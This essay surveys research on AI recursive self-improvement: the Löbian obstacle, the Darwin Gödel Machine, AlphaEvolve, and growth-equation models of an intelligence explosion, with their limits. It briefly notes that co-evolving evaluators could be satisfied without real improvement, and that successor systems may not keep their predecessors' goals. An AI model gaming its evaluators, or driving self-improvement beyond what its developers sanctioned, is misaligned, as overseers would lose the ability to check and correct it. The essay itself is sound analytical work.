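Step 2 needs a proof that the successor's rules of reasoning never lead to a falsehood. If the successor uses the same rules as the agent, the agent has to prove this about its own rules, which includes proving that they are consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The logician Martin Löb proved a stronger limit, that such a system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. The agent therefore cannot approve such a successor,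 even an obviously harmless one, and this problem is called the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, a 2013 paper, points out that the agent cannot even vouch for the reasoning it uses before the change.

Simply adding an axiom that the successor's reasoning is sound makes matters worse. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is for someone to press a button at some point. It can press the button now or wait and face the same choice later. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. It reasons the same way at every later moment, so it never presses the button.

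Another approach is to give each successor weaker rules. An agent can start with a system that proves the soundness of a slightly weaker one, which proves the soundness of a still weaker one, and so on. With seven levels above the bottom, the agent can rewrite itself only seven times. Fallenstein and Soares also describe an endless sequence of systems, each able to prove the next one sound for a limited class of statements. This method lets their simplified agent rewrite itself without limit, but they could not extend it to the Gödel machine.

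To justify a switch, the Gödel machine must prove that switching is better than staying as it is. But if its rules were inconsistent, it could prove anything, so even without switching it might later happen to "prove" that the best possible plan is best and adopt it. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any switch is strictly better. If they are right, this blocks even an example that Schmidhuber thought might be easy to prove, in which the machine doubles the speed of part of its own proof searcher.

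Reasoning with probabilities may avoid the obstacle. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport start from the philosopher Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason this way. They sketch proofs that, under certain assumptions, agents that maximise expected utility have no reason to modify themselves. They are not satisfied with these results. One proof covers an agent that chooses all its future actions in a single calculation, which no powerful agent could do in practice. Another assumes that the agent's separate decisions already fit together well, which is close to assuming the trust they wanted to explain. Fallenstein and Soares also mention a probabilistic system meant to avoid the obstacle that had nearly the same problem with the button.

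Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff began work on these questions in a paper announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of very similar agents, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Despite the obstacle, a developer or an AI system that accepts strong evidence instead of proof can keep building better successors, but without certainty that the next one will reason soundly.

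### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single programming agent, which consists of a language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent's task is to improve that program. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never change.

Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
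2. The parent examines records of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, and the most promising agents then attempt up to 200 tasks.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents had learned to view and replace small parts of a file. They had also learned to make several attempts at a task and let a model choose the best one.

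When a system picks the best of many agents on a small test, it partly picks the luckiest. On Polyglot, the winning agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only 30.7% on the full test. The SWE-bench figure may also be somewhat too high, because the final tasks included those used in the search.

Two comparisons tested the design. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improved agents never modified others. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, which is evidence that the improved agents were better at making further improvements. In the other, the system kept only its latest version, and a bad change made later progress harder. With the archive, the line of agents that led to the best one on SWE-bench recovered from two drops in its score.

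Zhang, Hu and colleagues also put different models into the original and final programs and ran them on SWE-bench:

| Model | Original program | Final program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The final program helped every model, so at least some of the system's improvements were not specific to one model. But the program's score ranged from 33% to 59.5% depending on the model. Rewriting the program around a model can bring out more of the model's ability, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the model still limits the result. They left for future work a version that could rewrite its training code and produce a new model. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

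People also set the tests and the rules for choosing parents, and these stayed fixed. The design assumes that an agent that gets better at the tests also gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible when the tests are programming tasks, because modifying an agent is also a programming task. But an agent that gets better at translation might not get better at editing its own code.

Later systems loosen these restrictions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes into account how well an agent's descendants perform, so an agent with a mediocre score can still count as a good parent. *Hyperagents* (2026) combines the part that does the task and the part that produces new agents in one program, and lets the system edit both. The system can therefore improve its own improvement procedure, and the method extends beyond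 programming. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe, changes the evaluators along with the agents. This removes a fixed ceiling on the score but risks making the evaluator easier to satisfy without improving the agents.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a similar loop to improve programs other than itself. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, describes the process. A person writes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that automatically scores any proposed program. Language models suggest changes to programs from a database. The system runs the changed programs and adds the best correct ones to the database. To avoid filling the database with near-copies, the system can develop separate populations or keep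 the best program of each type, such as the best short one.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications of individual numbers to multiply two 4×4 matrices. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice reduces this to 49. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that needs 48. This saves only 2%, but the saving compounds when a program divides larger matrices into blocks, divides those into smaller blocks, and applies the method at each level. For two 4,096×4,096 matrices, it would come to about 12%. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14.

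Training a model consists largely of matrix multiplication, so faster ways to multiply matrices can speed up AI development. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to suggest changes to code, made one important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster and so cut training time by 1%. AI therefore helped produce its own successor faster, though only slightly.

AlphaEvolve keeps its models' weights fixed during the search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with TTT-Discover, a system that adapts a model's weights to the particular problem it is working on. Both approaches need a score to optimize, and in AI research, getting a reliable score may require a training run.

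### Training a new model

Building a successor model takes six kinds of work, which overlap in practice:

1. **Ideas.** Researchers, or AI agents, propose changes to the model's structure, its data or the way it learns. An agent can write a proposal in minutes.
2. **Experiments.** They try the changes on small models, which typically takes from hours to weeks. A change that helps a small model may not help a large one, so promising ideas need larger trials.
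3. **Data.** Developers collect and filter text and create practice problems, often with the help of existing models. This continues throughout the project.
4. **The main training run.** For a large model, this can take three months or more.
5. **Post-training.** Developers then refine the model's answers and skills.
6. **Testing.** They measure what the model can do and whether it is safe enough to use. If it falls short, they may have to return to an earlier stage.

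Companies seldom publish a full training timetable, but the Chinese company DeepSeek gave detailed figures for the computing used to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. On the company's 2,048 chips, the main run would have taken about 54 days. Training the model to handle longer texts would have added two and a half days, and post-training only two and a half hours. These figures leave out earlier research and experiments. Post-training has also become more important since then, so they are a poor guide to how computing is now divided between the stages.

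AI companies choose this slow route because training is the only good method anyone has for setting billions of weights at once. A model cannot simply read its weights and correct them. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out that the weights are far too many to fit into the text a model can take in, and that there is no established evidence that models in use can inspect and control their own weights. Training also lets developers judge the result by testing it, so they don't need to prove beforehand that it will be better.

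When an AI builds its successor, the "self" in self-improvement is usually a line of different systems. Ord describes a first AI that creates a second, which creates a third, and he counts this as recursive self-improvement even if each one is entirely new. The second system may start from random weights. It inherits only what reaches it through code, data and training methods, not the first system's memories. The first system does not become more intelligent, and it can keep running beside its replacement. This process does not settle whether the new system has the same goals as the old one.

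### When improvement compounds and when it degrades

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another at least as complex as itself. His design had a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates the blueprint and a controller that operates both. The blueprint describes all three parts, and each new machine receives a copy. Later machines inherit any random change to the blueprint, so the machines can evolve. He thought that machines below a certain complexity could produce only simpler ones, but that above it "the phenomenon of synthesis, if properly arranged, can become explosive".

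Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose a similar threshold for self-improving AI, the introspection threshold. By introspection they mean a system's ability to simulate its own operation, whether or not it has experiences. They construct a program that reads its own code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result and writes a modified version, which then does the same. They conjecture that only a system with this structure can keep improving itself without outside help, and that systems below the threshold accumulate errors or stop improving.

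They prove part of this. Their program can turn itself into any other program in a finite number of steps. Conversely, a self-contained program that can deliberately modify every part of itself must include a complete description of itself. But "any other program" includes worse ones, so these results don't show that the program will improve. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang avoid this problem by scoring only what the program does within the limited simulation, so in effect they also replace proof with a test.

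They conclude that there is no good evidence that today's language models have crossed the threshold. Models have patchy knowledge of their own abilities. In one study they review, a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on examples of that behaviour. In another, covering 21 models, researchers found no sign that models have special access to information about themselves.

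The conjectured threshold applies to a self-contained program that must modify every part of itself, so it matters less for AI companies. To improve its models, a company also uses training code, chips, tests and people, none of which has to fit inside the model. Human researchers have produced better models year after year without a complete description of their own brains, and an AI system that writes training code for its successor doesn't need to simulate itself either.

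The evidence Zhang, Yuan and Zhang collect on failed self-improvement is more useful here. When researchers asked language models to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, the answers often got worse. Another method had a model repeatedly criticise and revise its work, but the gains stopped after a few rounds. These studies date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may do better.

Training on a model's own output can also cause model collapse, in which each generation loses some of the variety of the last. Suppose a word appears in one sentence in a thousand. A model that writes a thousand sentences has about a 37% chance of never using it. If the word is missing and each later model trains only on the output of the one before, the word may never reappear.

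New information from outside the loop can prevent this. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that running a program, checking a proof or doing an experiment adds independent information, while replaying a stored history does not. For example, if a model writes a thousand proofs and a proof checker accepts ten, the checker has supplied information about which ones were right, and the next model can learn from those ten.

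How far a loop can go therefore depends on how accurate its test is. Suppose that 10 of every 100 proposed changes help, and that each of the other 90 does as much harm as a good change does good. A test that passes 80% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones will accept 8 good changes and 18 bad ones, so the system will get worse. If the test passes only 5% of the bad changes, it will accept 8 good changes and 4 or 5 bad ones, and the system will improve. But if only 1 in 100 changes helps later on, about six of every seven changes the same test accepts will be harmful. A system that keeps improving may therefore need better and better tests, which for AI research often means larger experiments.

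## When the feedback loop accelerates

AI systems that build better AI systems could do so at a rising, steady or falling pace. Economists have long studied a similar question about technology in general, because inventions help people make further inventions. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995.

### The growth equation

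As Ord writes it, Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In models of AI, A is software quality, usually the amount of AI work that a fixed amount of compute yields, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The other symbols have the following meanings:

- L is research labour, the number of researchers at work.
- δ is how productive each researcher is.
- λ is the return to more labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, that takes four times as many, because they duplicate work and get in each other's way.
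- β is how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same team raises A by the same percentage every year. If it is 1, the team adds only the same amount every year, so its percentage gain halves each time A doubles.

If a fixed number of humans do all the research and β is above 0, the percentage growth rate of software quality, A, keeps falling. Jones attributes the exponential growth of technology to the exponentially growing population it has supported. When the research workforce, L, grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r. If r is 2, each doubling of the workforce brings two doublings of software quality.

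Once AI systems do all the research, the size of the workforce depends on A itself. It equals the available compute, C, multiplied by the work that each unit of compute yields, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, k, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

The exponent p contains both sides of the contest. Better software enlarges the workforce, which adds λ, while ideas become harder to find, which subtracts β. Solving the equation shows that each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before:

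| p | How A grows | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | By the same amount each year | Takes twice as long |
| 0.5 | With the square of time | Takes 41% longer |
| 1 | Exponentially | Takes the same time |
| 1.5 | To infinity by a fixed date | Takes 71% as long |
| 2 | To infinity by a fixed date | Takes half as long |

In the last two rows, each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 2. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

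Progress accelerates when p is above 1, or equivalently, when the ratio λ/β is above 1. Ord uses the letter "r" for p, while Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio. If r is the ratio, then p − 1 = β(r − 1), so the ratio alone determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the ratio is 2, p is 1.3, and each doubling takes 81% as long as the last. If λ is 2 and β is 1, the ratio is again 2, but p is 2 and each doubling takes half as long as the last.

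The step from software quality to labour is easiest to justify when A measures the efficiency of running AI systems, since a developer who can run each AI researcher on half the compute can run twice as many. If better software instead produces more capable researchers, modellers have to decide how many ordinary researchers each one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, but call this assumption potentially questionable. Ord points out that the efficiency version describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks it may be a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

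### Solomonoff's infinity point

Computer scientists wrote down equations of this kind before economists took an interest in AI. The simplest version, with p = 2, is the speed argument that Hutter traced to Solomonoff. Speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after another half a year, and so on, becoming infinite after four years.

The original model, which Solomonoff (1985) published in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is less abrupt and includes money. It starts when machines first approach human ability at computer science, before they have added much to the research. The research community, c, counts both humans and machines. At the start, c and the computing power that a dollar buys, x, both equal 1. Two equations then describe what happens:

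- dc/dt = Rx. The community grows as fast as spending on AI, R, can buy new machines. R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community.
- d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733c. If c stayed at 1, computing power per dollar would double every four years, which was the trend in 1985. A community twice as large would halve that time.

Solomonoff calculated that c would become infinite after 4.62 years if R was 1, after 11.11 years if it was 0.1 and after 21.51 years if it was 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much would therefore make the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the loop. He estimated that the hardware for ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would give the 11-year figure.

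He did not expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He thought the weakest assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. Until then, that fall had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. His equations also don't account for ideas getting harder to find, although chip makers have needed more and more researchers to keep up the pace.

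*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a related model by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which computers add their power to that of human researchers. At first, humans do nearly all the work and computer speed grows exponentially. If humans alone would double computer speed every 18 months, computers speed up progress by only about 5% six and a half years before computer speed becomes infinite in the model, and by 58% a little over two years before. In this model, an observer who looked only at the pace of progress would have little warning.

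### Tenfold speed in seventeen months

Chan and colleagues use the growth equation to estimate how quickly AI progress could accelerate after full automation. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of central estimates from historical data on three fields of AI research. That makes p 1.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. (The ratio λ/β also comes to 1.39 here, but only because β is almost exactly 1.)

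For the first doubling, they use 4.5 months, the time in which better software currently doubles the efficiency of training. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine, which take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Continuing the same series shows what happens next:

| Doublings | Months elapsed | Length of the last doubling | Increase in A | Speed of progress |
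|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 months | 2-fold | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 10.6 | 2.6 months | 8-fold | 2.3 times |
| 6 | 15.2 | 1.2 months | 64-fold | 5 times |
| 9 | 17.3 | 16 days | 512-fold | 11 times |
| 20 | 18.9 | 19 hours | 1 million-fold | 220 times |
| 30 | 19.0 | 1.3 hours | 1 billion-fold | 3,300 times |

All the doublings together take 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months, so the model reaches infinity less than two months after the ninth doubling. The model must therefore fail before then. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that some problems need steps in sequence, hardware can run only so fast, and r must eventually fall below 1. Their calculation needs the equation to hold only for nine doublings.

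The result depends heavily on λ. Ord's version of the equation caps it at 1, since additional researchers tend to duplicate one another's work. At 1.40, doubling the workforce would make progress 2.6 times as fast. In an afterthought to his essay, Solomonoff argued that a machine with n times the capacity should produce much more than n times the science, because the parts of one large machine can share everything they know, while human scientists communicate through a narrow verbal channel. But that would not explain a value above 1 in the historical data, which describe the work of human researchers.

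If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, p would be 0.99, and progress would slow very slightly instead of accelerating. If λ were 1 but the ratio λ/β stayed the same, β would be 0.72, and reaching tenfold speed would take about 23 months. An error in the ratio therefore matters more than an error that scales λ and β together.

The whole timetable also scales with the length of the first doubling. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, which leaves out any jump in speed when millions of AI researchers first join the work. If that jump shortened the first doubling to a little over two months, tenfold speed would arrive in less than nine months.

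Some economists reject such equations because of the infinity. Sandberg describes work on growth theory that requires knowledge to stay finite at every finite time, which leaves exponential growth as the only plausible option. He objects that a simplified model need not be accurate for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and physicists treat them as a sign of where the theory stops applying. Sandberg argues that we should judge a growth model by how well it fits the past and present.

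### Faster than exponential without a singularity

With the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a result of raising A to a power, which is a convenient choice but not the only possible one. He replaces it with an arbitrary function, f(A), that is always positive. The time needed to climb from A to A + dA is then dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the date of the singularity:

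t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If this sum is finite, A reaches infinity by that date. If it is infinite, A never does, however fast it grows.

The function f(A) = A log A narrowly avoids a singularity. Starting from A = 2, its successive doublings take times roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without bound, so A stays finite at every date. It still grows as the exponential of an exponential. Replacing log A with any power of it greater than 1, such as (log A)^1.01, would produce a singularity.

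The next table compares this curve with an ordinary exponential and with Chan and colleagues' curve. All three take 4.5 months to double the first time.

| Months | Exponential | A log A | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1 doubling | 1 doubling | 1 doubling |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 13.5 | 3 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 18 | 4 | 15 | 10.9 |
| 22.5 | 5 | 31 | Infinite since month 19 |

The curve without a singularity is ahead for more than 18 months. Someone who measured all three curves then would have no reason to single out the last one as heading for infinity. Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from measurements over a limited period unless they already know the form of the equation. An intelligence measure that grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third would be growing faster than exponentially, but it would never reach infinity if that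 pattern continued.

A log A could describe a real process. In Ord's example, A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil had suggested the same form in a discussion with Vinge and Moravec, comparing it to a network that serves twice as many people when its users double but becomes only slightly more valuable to each. Ord admits that the range of functions between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that even a mild tendency for ideas to get harder to find could push a process out of it. He still thinks this intermediate kind of growth is likely, for a different reason.

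### Generation time

The growth equation assumes that every improvement in A enlarges the workforce immediately, but an improvement has to go through a design, a training run or a new chip before it helps with the next one. Ord calls the length of one trip around this loop the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He notes that a trip can take seconds when agents redesign the program that wraps a model, but takes months when it requires better pretraining and decades when it requires a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips.

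If A changes only at the end of each generation, the differential equation becomes a rule for getting from one generation to the next:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. The stepwise version has only reached 2 by then, and continues with 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It never reaches infinity, because each step adds a finite amount and only finitely many steps have happened by any date. With six-month generations, A would still pass ten trillion within three years.

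To get a singularity from steps, the steps must become shorter. Ord writes T(n) for the duration of the nth generation and ΔA(n) for the improvement it brings, and he proves that A has a singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- ΣT(n) is finite. All the infinitely many generations together take a limited time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time.
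- ΣΔA(n) is infinite. The improvements add up to more than any finite level.

The proof has three cases. If infinitely many generations need unlimited time, only finitely many can happen before any given date, and their improvements cannot add up to infinity. If the improvements have a finite total, A never exceeds it. If the generations take a finite total time and their improvements add up to infinity, all the generations finish by some date, and A passes every finite level before then.

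Neither condition can make up for the other. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast, but the generation times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. Now suppose the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The generation times have a finite sum and the additions to A do not, so both conditions hold and A becomes infinite in a finite time.

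But the second process would take about a hundred years to reach its singularity, and after fifty years A would have risen by only about 69. The first would complete about 12,000 generations within ten years. Whether a process has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how much it will change within a human lifetime.

Doubling time can't replace generation time in the theorem. If each generation takes six months and successive generations multiply A by 2, 4 and 16, the average doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half. Doubling time can keep falling towards zero even though the constant generation time rules out a singularity. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and post-training.

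In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes 16 days, much less time than a large training run. As a rough check, suppose that the AI workforce in their model starts from the same growth rate but improves only once per generation. Progress would then reach tenfold speed after about 27 months with three-month generations, or about three years with six-month generations, instead of 17 months. In both cases, progress would still accelerate greatly, but it would not become infinitely fast at 19 months.

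*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar result with an equation in which improvements feed back into research after a delay, τ. Its recursive reproduction number, R, is the ratio of the strength of this feedback to the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. If capability is the logarithm of A, the standard growth equation is the special case of Burtsev's equation with no delay, and R equals λ/β.

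More staff or compute can speed up this amplification only to a point. The rate approaches a limit of (ln R)/τ, at which a small lead in capability grows by a factor of R per cycle. If R is 1.4 and a cycle takes six months, the lead can at most roughly double in a year. The developer can raise this limit only by shortening the cycle or strengthening the feedback. Burtsev also finds that a process just above the threshold amplifies so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress.

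### When infinity means 100%

A singularity can also come from the choice of measure. Ord gives the example of an AI system's mean time between failures, which is how long it can work on a certain kind of task before making a mistake. Suppose the system completes 90% of tasks correctly and improves by one percentage point a month:

| Month | Tasks completed correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
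|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column follows the growth equation with p = 2 exactly and reaches infinity when the equation predicts, but this only means that the system has stopped making mistakes on these tasks. Physicists had a similar problem with Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which contained infinities at the black hole's edge and centre. It took them decades to establish that only the one at the edge came from the choice of coordinates.

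Ord applies the point to the time horizon measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The time horizon measures a model's ability by how long humans take to do the tasks the model can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the types of task tested. A system with that score could still be worse than people at learning from few examples or at creative work, and another system could be far better than it even at the tested skills.

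Unlimited software efficiency would give an AI system the equivalent of unlimited compute, but Ord doubts that today's methods would turn that compute into ability in every field. Developers train models most successfully where a program can check the answers. In other fields, performance might level off however much compute was available.

Measuring progress by the logarithm of A instead of A itself doesn't change whether there is a singularity, because if A reaches infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. It can change whether growth is faster than exponential. When A grows as the exponential of an exponential, its logarithm grows only exponentially. A report that AI progress has become "super-exponential" therefore means little unless it specifies the scale. Ord warns that the choice of scale is often arbitrary, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how A should weigh gains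 in efficiency against gains in capability.

### How the acceleration might end

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall all the way to zero. The loops that take seconds affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. The longer loops can shrink considerably, but each probably has some minimum duration. If every generation improves A by a fixed percentage, this produces a sequence of phases:

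1. Humans do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI systems take over more of the work, and generations become shorter. The growth rate rises, so A grows faster than exponentially.
3. Generations reach their minimum duration. A grows exponentially again, at a much higher rate.
4. A approaches a ceiling, growth slows, and the curve flattens into a plateau.

For example, if each generation improves A by 20% and the generation time falls from six months to one, the doubling time falls from about 23 months to a little under four. It stays there until the ceiling begins to slow growth. If each generation instead added a fixed amount to A, growth in the third phase would be linear.

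Ord doesn't find the absence of a singularity reassuring. Even if AI systems only sped up the human trajectory tenfold, without changing its shape, a decade of progress would happen every year.

The plateau could come at very different heights. Ord names six kinds of ceiling:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that favoured its opponent, and could not predict a chaotic system far into the future.
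- **Intelligence for a given amount of resources.** Even the best possible design would at first have the resources of one star, out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion to others would be slow.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other kind of program on the same computers.
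- **Training data.** The available data lack much of what people know, particularly what they never put into words.
- **The starting system.** Progress may stall before any of these limits because of weaknesses in the AI that began the process.

A simple way to include a ceiling, K, is to subtract a term that starts tiny and grows until it cancels further progress. For exponential growth, this gives dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. The curve looks exponential while A is far below K, then levels off. Ord suggests treating faster growth the same way.

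A ceiling on software improvement can also limit how fast progress becomes. In Chan and colleagues' example, reaching ten times today's speed requires A to rise more than 360-fold. If software could improve only a hundredfold before reaching a limit, the equation would give at most about six times today's speed, and less if progress began to slow before the limit. If software could improve only tenfold, the maximum would be about two and a half times today's speed. The size of the explosion therefore depends on how much software can still improve, which r and λ do not measure.

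Burtsev's simulations also combine acceleration with a ceiling. He places a human-level system halfway to the limit of current methods and a superintelligent one four-fifths of the way there. In his model, getting from the first to the second takes 72 years without feedback from AI to AI research, 53 years with weak feedback that never pushes R above 1, and less than six months with the strongest feedback he tried. In every case, R is below 1 as the system nears the limit. He chose the numbers to illustrate different types of behaviour, so they are not forecasts.

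Burtsev's limit applies only to a particular set of methods. A new architecture or training method could raise it and start another period of rapid growth, so there could be several explosions with plateaus between them. Ord adds that people who assume an explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence may greatly overestimate the resulting system. Two explosions that began with different hardware, algorithms or data might end at different levels.

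## What could slow or stop the loop

The growth equation predicts acceleration when r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. But it leaves out much of what AI research needs. Researchers must run experiments, find training data, wait for training runs to finish and, for now, do part of the work themselves. Chan and colleagues think that automation could overcome these obstacles, though they describe the evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect.

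### Ideas that get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, compares research effort with its results. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress took more and more research. The eighteen-fold rise in effort that Thorstad cites against Bostrom comes from their chip data.

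AI researchers have also used up some easy gains that can only be made once. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

But r can be above 1 even when ideas are getting harder to find. If progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of the results divided by the growth rate of research effort. Chip capacity doubled 21 or 22 times while effort doubled just over four times, so r for chips was about 5. Bloom and his co-authors measured effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as researchers. Automation would multiply labour, and r for labour alone would be lower, as Chan and colleagues point out.

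For AI itself, Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 article for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers in a field as a proxy for research effort, and measured progress by the fall in compute needed for a given result. They did this for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. The seventeen-month calculation uses the averages of λ and β across the three fields.

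Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) also estimated r for computer chess, and Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) did so for computer vision. In the Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson (2025) compared efficiency gains with the growth of research inputs in several areas of software. Tadepalli's estimate mainly concerns the efficiency of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run.

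| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Above 1 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
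| *Efficiency vs Capability* | Mostly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges span 1. Ho and Whitfill report 90% intervals, and only the one for language models lies entirely above 1.

The data also have faults that wider intervals would not fix. Counting papers on language models misses research from other fields, such as the computer vision work that contributed much to the "residual connections" in today's models. If the missing researchers were in universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than in companies, the true r is higher than the estimates. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume it was constant.

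Another fault probably makes the estimates too high. Compute grew rapidly throughout the period, and some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on that growth. If so, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would get less from the same research than the estimates imply.

Ho and Whitfill tried a second method that counts compute as a research input. From late 2022, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while language models each year needed about a third as much training compute as the year before to get the same result. If compute accounts for two thirds of research spending, these figures give an r of about 0.96. Changing the measure of effort moves the estimate for language models from well above the threshold to slightly below it.

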